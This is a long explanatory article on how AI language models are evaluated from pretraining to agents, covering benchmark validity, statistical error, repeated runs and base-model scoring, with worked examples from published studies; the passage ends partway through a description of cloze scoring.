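# What AI evaluations are for, and when their scores can be trusted, from pretraining to working agents

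## What is tested at each stage of development, and what the result decides

AI evaluation means giving an AI system a set of tasks, scoring its output, and using the scores to make decisions about the system. The most familiar tool is the benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, for instance, is a collection of school math word problems, and a model earns a point for each final answer that matches the answer key. Developers of language models run such tests from early in training until well after release, for very different reasons. An engineer choosing between two sets of training data and a safety team deciding whether to hold a model back may use the same benchmark, but a score good enough for the engineer's decision can easily mislead the safety team.

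### How developers build a language model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are pieces of text ranging from one character to a whole word. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks the most probable token or draws one partly at random, appends it, and repeats. The guidebook by Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, describes two ways to evaluate a model using this process. An evaluator can let the model write an answer and grade it, or supply several possible answers and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

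Most of the computing goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions, so it may continue a bare question with another question. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a much smaller and better-chosen body of text, heavy in mathematics, code and worked questions. Developers often then extend the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

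Post-training makes the base model follow instructions, reason or act. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model example answers to imitate, and often preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

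An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools and changing files, databases or websites. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The grader is whatever turns an output into a score. It can be a comparison with an answer key, a test program, a check on the final state of a database, another model or a person.

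### Who uses the score, and for what decision

| Stage | Who uses the score | Decision | Property that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | Researchers choosing data and recipes | Which candidate to train at full size | A stable ranking: small experiments put candidates in the order the full run would |
| Post-training | The team tuning the model | Which version to keep, what to repair | Scores reflect useful answers and expose lost abilities |
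| Release | Developers, buyers, regulators | Which model to ship, buy or hold back | Equal conditions for every model |
| Agentic use | Whoever hands work to the system | How much autonomy to grant, when to withdraw it | The whole system completes work reliably and safely |

The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full record of these decisions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models stage by stage, with the data, the saved intermediate versions (checkpoints) and the scores. Pretraining took over 90% of the computing for the base models. The larger base model has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its pretraining ran for about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and then for 35 days on 1,024.

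Hardly anyone would repeat a run of that size to compare two recipes, so the team tested its options on small models. To choose the mix of data sources, they trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and scored them all. They then fitted a formula that predicts scores from the mix and searched for the mix with the best predicted score. The small models' absolute scores hardly matter, as long as the mix that ranks first at 30 million parameters would still rank first, or close to it, at 32 billion.

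That is hard to establish with small models, because they do no better than chance on many maths, code and multiple-choice tests, and the gaps between candidates are often smaller than the noise. Ettinger and colleagues therefore scored small models in bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs per byte of text to encode a reference answer (lower is better). They used a second suite for larger runs, and held back four benchmarks until Olmo 3's release to check whether they had tuned the model to the tests they used during development.

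Later in base-model training, developers often have to weigh a gain in one ability against a loss in others. When the team tested ways of extending the context window, a blend with 66% long documents lowered scores on a set of ordinary benchmarks by 2.5 points, while a blend with 34% lowered them by only 0.8, so the team used the 34% blend.

After post-training, the model has to produce an answer that somebody could use, so the evaluator normally grades what it writes. The team also needs to know which abilities the training damaged. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, a further three weeks of reinforcement learning raised the score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score had already fallen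 from 37.0 after preference tuning to 31.9 after the first round of reinforcement learning. These losses are much larger than the run-to-run standard deviations that Ettinger and colleagues measured, about 1.2 points for AlpacaEval and 0.2 for PopQA. They released the model anyway, which seems reasonable for a model whose main purpose is reasoning, but a company building a chat assistant might have kept the earlier checkpoint.

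At release, people compare one developer's model with another's, but the conditions are rarely equal. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture by one of the Olmo 3 authors, says that laboratories push up their scores on about 50 prioritised evaluations and publish a subset at the end. Each laboratory also uses its own prompts and its own software for running the model. The differences between models can also be small. Anthropic and OpenAI both released coding models on February 5, 2026, and Interconnects' essay comparing them, *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), described the differences as "fine margins". In Lambert's view, the headline benchmarks did not show which one to use, and people found the differences by using the models on long tasks. Open Evals recommends reading any claim to first place as meaning only that the model did best on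 these samples of this task, which the evaluator hopes are a good proxy for the ability.

Agent evaluations test the whole system, including the harness, usually to decide whether to let it act. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes evaluation at this stage as a gate whose results determine whether an organisation deploys the system, widens its autonomy or rolls back a change. One success is weak evidence for such decisions. Suppose an agent rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7³, or 34.3%. Pass@3 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts, but an airline that lets the agent handle three customers unsupervised should look at pass^3. Both calculations assume that attempts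 are independent and equally hard, which won't be exactly true with real customers.

Much confusion about benchmarks comes from using a test built for one purpose to serve another. El Filali and Bedar distinguish three purposes: checking whether a change broke anything (non-regression testing), ranking models, and scientifically assessing an ability such as reasoning. They consider the third the most fragile because such abilities have no widely accepted definition, even for humans. Non-regression testing can be useful without one. If a model loses 20 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, after a change of data, its builders have learned something important, whether or not MMLU measures "knowledge" in any deep sense.

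### Why the benchmarks keep changing

Lambert divides the recent history of post-training evaluation into periods and argues that each period's popular benchmarks reflect what developers were then training for. Before post-training became standard, evaluators had only base models to test. They put a few solved examples in the prompt, usually five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, so the model would continue the pattern.

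In the chat era (2022–23), models began to answer plain questions directly. Developers cared about style and basic knowledge, and evaluators began to use other models as judges, in tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, alongside human votes in Chatbot Arena. In the multi-skill era (2023–24), post-training aimed to improve mathematics, code, factuality and safety as well as chat, and evaluation suites expanded to cover these areas. In the reasoning and tools era (2024–26), models wrote long chains of thought before answering. Earlier tests had drawn questions from material on the internet, but graduate students and professors wrote the questions for tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The current era, as of 2026, is about agents and real work. GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, uses tasks from people with an average of 14 years' experience in their industry.

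The periods overlap, and old tests stay in use in later ones. MMLU has been used in all of them, but the way it is scored has changed. Evaluators used to compare the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters, and now they commonly ask for written reasoning and then look for the letter. So two MMLU scores from different years may come from quite different procedures.

Lambert says every period ends in saturation, meaning scores come so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates models. The ceiling is usually 90–95%, because some answer keys are wrong. A saturated benchmark can still be useful to a builder. According to El Filali and Bedar, a suite built to drive improvement starts with tasks that agents mostly fail, and once agents pass nearly all of them, it serves to catch regressions.

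### One maths benchmark from pretraining to release

MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, appears at every stage of the Olmo 3 record, but the meaning of its score changes.

| Point in training (32-billion-parameter model) | MATH score |
|---|---|
| Small experiments | Bits per byte, no accuracy |
| After pretraining | 26.7 |
| After midtraining | 46.9 |
| After context extension | 42.9 |
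| After supervised fine-tuning | 95.6 |
| After preference tuning | 95.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.1 |
| After extended reinforcement learning | 96.2 |

The 20-point gain in midtraining is evidence that the new data had the effect the team wanted. It is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability, because the team deliberately included a lot of maths problems in that data. The score also varies with the random seed. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice with different seeds and got 46.5 and 44.1, then averaged the two models' parameters to get the version that scored 46.9. A two-point gap between two data recipes, with one run of each, would therefore give a researcher little reason to prefer either.

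Extending the context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens lowered the score by four points, a loss the team accepted to get the longer context. Elsewhere the team reports a slightly different score for the finished base model, 43.8, so the last digit is imprecise.

The score then more than doubles after supervised fine-tuning. This stage used hundreds of thousands of maths examples with full reasoning, so some of the gain surely comes from learning. But the fine-tuned model also reasons at length before it answers, and the test is different. The post-training suite gives no solved examples, allows up to 32,768 tokens, strips out the reasoning and compares the final answer flexibly with the key. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much each of these causes contributed to the 53-point gain.

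After that, MATH stops being informative. The last three steps add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points, while the standard deviation between repeated runs is about 0.25. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the same four versions scored 66.2, 70.7, 72.5 and 78.1, so a team that looked only at MATH might have stopped training while the model was still improving.

Comparisons between models don't always carry over from one stage to the next either. As base models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B scored 56.7 on MATH and Olmo 3 scored 43.8. After each developer's own post-training, Qwen 2.5 scored 80.2 and Olmo 3 scored 96.2. Much of that reversal probably comes from the long reasoning that Olmo 3 learned and Qwen 2.5 did not. Some gaps do persist. Apertus 70B was far behind both models at both stages, scoring 17.4 and then 36.2.

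Comparing one model's scores before and after a training stage is usually safer than comparing different models. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports scores for two smaller models on the base-model benchmarks from Olmo 3, before and after midtraining. The average rose from 27.9 to 46.3 for one and from 26.2 to 40.5 for the other. Because one model used about 16% less compute and ran on different software, the paper concentrates on the change within each model. Even this comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the evaluators allowed inputs of 8,000 tokens before midtraining and 64,000 after it.

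### Typical performance and the most a model could do

All of these MATH scores estimate typical performance, meaning how often a model succeeds under ordinary settings. Safety decisions often need an estimate of the most the model could do for someone who works hard to get it. Anthropic's safety policy, which El Filali and Bedar quote, defines evaluations as tests that give "early warning when a model is approaching a capability threshold", and a warning based on typical performance may come too late.

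Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts. Its typical performance is 1%, but someone who can try 100 times and recognise a success has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar case, in which a team led by Phuong repeated its trials and found that the best results came from low-probability outputs. The models were able to do the tasks but unlikely to do them on a given attempt.

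Retries are only one part of elicitation, the work on prompts, tools and settings that brings out what a model can do. The harness can matter more than retries. Lambert gives an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. In one of its environments, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by hand for it.

A success shows that the model can do the task, provided the grader was right, but a failure shows only that it didn't with that harness, budget and number of attempts. So a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, unless the evaluators tried about as hard as a determined user would to get the model to succeed. Buyers face the opposite problem, because results from the hand-built harness would badly overstate what an ordinary customer gets.

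### Validity, reliability and the chain from item to claim

Whether a score supports a decision is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports the claim drawn from a score. The idea comes from psychology. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits Cronbach and Meehl with formalising construct validity, where a construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or "reasoning". On this view, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without specifying the claim, since the same score may support a narrow claim well and a broad one badly.

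*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the main kinds of evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model is good at fixing software bugs and cite a benchmark of small bugs in Python programs.

- Content validity is about coverage. The benchmark has no large programs and no other languages, so it covers only part of the ability.
- Criterion validity is about agreement with an outside yardstick, such as the share of the model's fixes that the owners of real software accept. The evidence is concurrent if both measurements come from the same time, and predictive if the score forecasts later results.
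- Convergent validity means that the scores correlate with other tests of bug fixing.
- Discriminant validity means that they correlate much less with tests of something else, such as historical trivia.

A reliable measurement gives nearly the same result when the evaluator repeats it, as MATH does with its standard deviation of 0.25. It can still lack validity, just as a bathroom scale can show the same weight every morning and be a poor measure of fitness. An unreliable score can't support fine distinctions, even if the questions are well chosen. Writers on agents also use "reliability" to mean whether an agent succeeds every time, which pass^k measures. An agent that is unreliable in this sense can still get nearly the same score each time the evaluator repeats the test.

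Getting from an evaluation to a claim about the real world takes four steps, each building on the last. The model responds to test items, a grader turns the responses into a score, the evaluator infers an ability from the score, and someone bases a claim about the real world on that ability.

A model's answer can be scored wrongly because the answer key is wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Lambert objects that oganesson is synthetic and that chemists predict it to be a reactive solid, so a model that knows more chemistry could lose the point. Scoring errors also occur when software misreads a correct answer or when an agent's test environment is faulty.

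Two faults can make a test score a poor guide to ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses their standard names when discussing experiments on people who work with AI, and the same names apply to benchmarks. Construct under-representation means that the test covers only part of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability affects the score. AIME has the first fault if it is used to measure mathematical ability in general. Contestants sit it without calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and Bean and colleagues warn that success there would not predict performance on larger numbers. A strict output format is a common source of irrelevant variance, because a model may give the right answer but be marked wrong for its layout. An average over the whole test reveals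 neither fault. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators can find them only by examining single items and the responses to them.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence on this step in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. If the concept labels were good, two benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models similarly, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less.

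Model rankings from benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings often correlated as strongly between concepts as within them. In some cases, rankings correlated more strongly between benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple choice, than between benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

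Weak agreement between two safety tests may mean that one is bad, or that both are sound but define "safety" differently, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. The strong agreement among capability tests may reflect model size. The open models in the sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and across such a range big models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. Still, the result is a problem for a common way of grouping benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues grouped theirs for Olmo 3 on the assumption that two tests measure similar things if they rank models similarly. That is a sensible way to cut down a long list of scores, but if test format can produce the similarity, a cluster labeled "reasoning" may partly be a cluster of multiple-choice tests.

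The last step, from ability to a claim about the real world, depends on criterion evidence, which is usually the scarcest kind. To get it, someone has to collect results from actual use and compare them with the scores.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers consider any of this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was meant to measure (the phenomenon), the task, the metric and the designers' claims.

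Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were for terms whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used artificial tasks at least in part. Designers relied entirely on readily available data for 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly for another 27.0%. They used exact matching against an answer key for at least some of the scoring in 81.3%.

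The figures on claims are the most worrying. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell a real difference between models from luck. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the design reflects what users want could count. Fewer (31.2%) compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

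These percentages are less exact than they look. A second reviewer repeated the coding for 46 papers, and agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. Such moderate agreement is unsurprising when reviewers must judge whether a definition is "contested". The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and it stops in 2024, before most of the current agent benchmarks. The broad pattern would hold even with many coding errors, but it describes academic practice of a few years ago and may not apply to the private test suites that laboratories now depend on.

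From the review Bean and colleagues derived eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else, checking the effect of format and of any software that parses answers.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. State the limits of any data taken over from older tests.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test items in training data, by keeping some items private.
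6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for the intended reason.
8. Argue explicitly for the validity of the result.

Bean and colleagues then applied the list to GSM8K. The benchmark's designers wrote new questions, had people check them, and reported results over several runs. They also noticed that arithmetic mistakes could obscure a model's reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer the test to let every model answer with an expression that the grader evaluates, so that all models get the same help. They found no error analysis and recommended a private set of questions. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same type, probably because some of the original questions had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure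 of performance on grade-school maths questions, but that interpreting it as a measure of logical reasoning requires more justification.

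## How many questions and repeated runs a comparison needs

Suppose one agent solves 300 of 500 tasks (60%) and another solves 315 of them (63%). The second agent may be better, or it may have had better luck. Luck gets into a finished model's score in three ways. Whoever built the benchmark could have picked 500 other tasks of the same kind, and some of those would have suited the first agent better. The model normally draws its tokens partly at random, so a second attempt at the same task can end differently. And the software and hardware that run the model and the test can change the result. (While a model is still in training, its score also moves from one checkpoint to the next.)

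### Standard errors

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured score and the true score, which is what the model would get on the whole pool. For a model that scores 60% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 points. In about 95% of such tests, the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score. In this example, that range is 55.7% to 64.3%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. On a 30-question contest such as AIME, one question is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error for a model that scores 50% is 9.1 points.

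The formula covers the first two kinds of luck together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates them into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Repeating a test averages out prediction noise but not data noise. Which error to report depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the specific questions in a test from accuracy on all questions like them. A team checking whether an update broke any of its 500 regression tests needs only the first, while a claim that a model is good at fixing bugs needs the second, which is harder to estimate precisely.

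Run-to-run error can be much smaller than the error from the choice of tasks. In an experiment from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions and solved about 19.5%. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so its results varied on only 35. As a result, the run-to-run standard deviation of a session's score was 1.01 points, less than the 1.75 that the formula gives for 512 independent attempts. The standard error for new tasks of the same kind is about 3 points, because it also includes the variation between tasks, which repeated attempts don't reduce.

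Related questions cause a similar problem. MGSM's 2,500 maths questions are 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that fails one in English will probably fail it in German too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, such as two translations of one question, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average. The evaluator then sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the squared standard error. If the answers within a cluster always agree, the cluster counts as one question. For Anthropic models, the correction raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

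### Comparing two models on the same questions

If the two agents had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points, and a 3-point lead could easily be luck. But they attempted the same tasks, and agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so a paired comparison can give a smaller standard error. It scores each task 1 if only the second agent solves it, −1 if only the first does and 0 otherwise, then takes the average and its standard error. Suppose the second agent solves 45 tasks that the first fails, and fails 30 that the first solves. The lead is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to 1.7 and the 95% range runs from −0.4 to 6.4. This is better evidence of a real difference, but the range still includes zero, so the lead falls short of the usual threshold. If the agents had disagreed on fewer tasks, with 35 solved only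 by the second and 20 only by the first, the same lead would have just passed that threshold.

Readers who see only the headline scores can't do this calculation, but they can use a rule of thumb that Wang drew from more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the paired standard error is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. If two models score around 60% on 500 tasks, a lead under about 4.3 points is therefore doubtful.

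Pairing removes much of the data noise. Most of the remaining noise is usually prediction noise, which averaging repeated runs can reduce, so the two methods work well together. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the conventional 5% significance threshold. Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and Wang finds that using both typically lowers it to between 2 and 4.

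Evaluators can also run the calculation backwards, before the test, to find how many questions they need. Miller gives the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K)/δ²

where δ is the gap to detect and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' success rates varies from question to question. Each σ² is one model's prediction noise, and K is the number of answers per question. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a 3-point gap, Miller's example needs 969 questions, and he advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. But that example sets prediction noise to zero. With the noise Miller assumes in another example (σ² = 1/6 for each model) and one answer per question, the formula requires about 3,900.

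Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, doesn't fully remove prediction noise, and Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero, and its scores varied just as much at zero. Rounding differences in parallel computation are enough to change a token, and later tokens depend on earlier ones. For example, two runs of the same model at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording and used different search commands, and only one fixed the bug.

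### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The earlier example of a flight-booking agent started from a known success rate. In practice an evaluator has n attempts at a task, c of them successful, and must estimate pass@k from those. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these contain only failures. The share with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

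Each group of k attempts drawn from the n recorded attempts is a fair sample, so the share of groups with at least one success is an unbiased estimate of pass@k, meaning it is right on average. With 10 attempts, 3 successes and k = 2, the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. Putting the observed 30% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)² gives 0.51, and this shortcut is too low on average. The matching estimate for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where c is the number of successes. Here it is 3/45, or about 0.067. Evaluators then average the estimates over all tasks.

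An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, if its attempts are independent. This calculation doesn't work for a benchmark average of 90%, because success rates can differ between tasks. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8, the share of tasks it solves in all eight attempts, is 90%. Real agents fall between these two cases. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the second harness that Bjarnason and colleagues used. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) would have been 88% and its pass^5 (success in all five) about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%.

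Pass@1, the average success rate over single attempts, is the natural measure for comparing models in ordinary use. Pass@k suits users who can pick the best of several attempts, and pass^k suits unattended work.

### What repeats gained for Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues measured run-to-run variation by testing 14 models three times each and averaging the models' standard deviations.

| Group | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
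|---|---|
| High variance | GPQA 1.48, AlpacaEval 1.24, IFEval 0.88 |
| Stable | ZebraLogic 0.56, Omega 0.56, AIME 2024 0.54, HumanEvalPlus 0.46, AGIEval 0.43, BigBenchHard 0.39 |
| Very stable | LiveCodeBench 0.29, MBPPPlus 0.27, MATH 0.25, MMLU 0.22, PopQA 0.16 |

Some of this stability came from averaging scores over repeated answers, 32 per question for AIME and 10 for LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench was noisy but took little compute to run, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the repeats moved it out of the high-variance group. Averaging over K answers divides the standard deviation by √K, so with one answer per question it would be about 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 3 points on AIME. The repeats used considerable compute, and evaluation took 10–20% of the computing budget while the team developed its recipe on 7-billion-parameter models.

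Scores on small tests tend to vary most. *Jais 3* (2026), which documents Arabic-centred models, reports an average standard deviation of 3.1 points on a 100-question test and 0.2 or less on several large ones. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), AIME scores still varied by 0.7 to 1.2 points between repeats, even when averaged over 32 answers per question.

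None of these figures includes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If a model's chance of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across possible AIME questions, using only 30 questions would alone give a standard error of 5.3 points, no matter how many answers to each question the evaluator averaged.

### Small tests and published gains in reasoning

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined how far such noise had misled research on mathematical reasoning. They ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 random seeds (numbers that start the random draws) on the 30-question AIME 2024, the 40-question AMC 2023 and the 500-question MATH500. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest on the small tests. The 15-point figure is probably a gap between the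 best and worst seeds, since independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their later results, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on MATH500.

Settings affected scores about as much as seeds did. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which controls how many improbable tokens the software excludes, moved it by up to 8. The same model's scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Switching between two evaluation programs left R1-Distill's score at 26.6 but lowered another model's from 22.2 to 17.7, though with only three seeds that drop could be chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds for small tests and tuning temperature and top-p for each model.

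They then re-tested models that other groups had made from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15%. In the re-test, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME 2024, against 28.7 for R1-Distill. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only DeepScaleR, among the models built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, improved robustly across benchmarks. It scored 37.0 on AIME 2024.

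Their verdict on the others may be slightly too harsh. Their opening chart compares the gains with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs, but an average over ten seeds has a standard error about three times smaller than that spread. Measured against that standard error, FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 is also well above seed noise. But its gain fell to 4.7 points on AIME 2025, so it may depend partly on the questions.

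### Repeats and infrastructure for agents

For agents on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With that median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers cover only prediction noise, so they support claims only about those 500 tasks.

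Some methods improve an agent by having a model rewrite its prompts, memory or harness. Each use of such a method produces a different agent, so a fair comparison has to repeat the whole improvement process, not just the test. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied these methods in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. In 171 published results, the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, and only 6 results were averaged over more than one run of the process. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With one run each, a Terminal-Bench comparison of four methods would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

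Repeating runs doesn't help when they all share the same unsuitable set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest setting, which killed a task's container (its isolated computing environment) as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

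Crashes explain only part of that gap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, but scores changed by no more than noise, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With even more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points. Agents could now install large packages and run memory-intensive tests, so the extra resources made the benchmark easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

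Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used the same method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. The harness has to match too, since *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found gaps of up to 8 points between harnesses running the same model.

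### What to report, and what repeats cost

Draft guidance from NIST on automated benchmarks recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, as ExecutiveGov reports. To make a difference between two scores interpretable, an evaluator should state:

- the number of questions, clusters and attempts per question;
- the paired difference and its standard error, and whether that error covers new questions or only repeats of these ones;
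- the model version, harness, temperature and other sampling settings, and limits on output length;
- for agents, the limits on time, processors and memory, how strictly the software enforced them, and how many attempts failed because of infrastructure.

Publishing the result for every question would also let readers do the paired comparison themselves.

Repeated agent runs use many tokens and can cost thousands of dollars. The 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, comparing two agents on 500 tasks takes about 3.8 billion tokens if each agent attempts every task 9 times, and about 15 billion if each attempts it 36 times. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tested 32 combinations of benchmark, agent and method. Running all of them three times would have cost about $7,500.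 The researchers repeated 17 and assumed that the other 15 were about as noisy.

If more questions of the same kind are available, adding them makes a score more precise than spending the same budget on repeats. With a fixed budget of B attempts and K attempts per question, Miller's formula for the variance of a score becomes (K × data variance + prediction variance)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. Repeats are worthwhile when no more questions are available or when the decision depends on pass^k.

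## Scoring a base model that cannot yet follow instructions

Because a base model may continue a question with another question, evaluators usually supply the possible answers and compare their probabilities. For example, software can append "carbon dioxide" to "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?" and read the probability the model assigns to those tokens. This method also works early in training. Open Evals notes that tests requiring a written answer are usually too hard to be useful at that stage. The method requires the model's probabilities, which most commercial interfaces don't return.

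Evaluators also tend to put a few solved questions in the prompt, to give the model a pattern to continue. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, uses five hand-picked examples per test. It balances the correct answers across the letters, because four As and one B might suggest that A is usually right. It reports that using more than five examples generally makes little difference.

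### Cloze, lettered and hybrid questions

Evaluators put multiple-choice questions to a base model in three main formats.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question only | Probabilities of the full answers: "carbon dioxide", "oxygen" |
| Lettered | The question and the options, labelled A, B and so on | Probabilities of the letters |
| Hybrid | The question and the options, without labels | Probabilities of the full answers |

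Cloze scoring works as follows:

1. End the prompt with the question and the word "Answer:".
2. Append one option and run the model on the whole text.
3. Take the logarithm of the probability of each token in the option, given everything before it, and add these up. The sum is the option's log-likelihood.
4. Do the same for the other options, adjust for length if necessary, and mark the question correct if the right option has the highest score.

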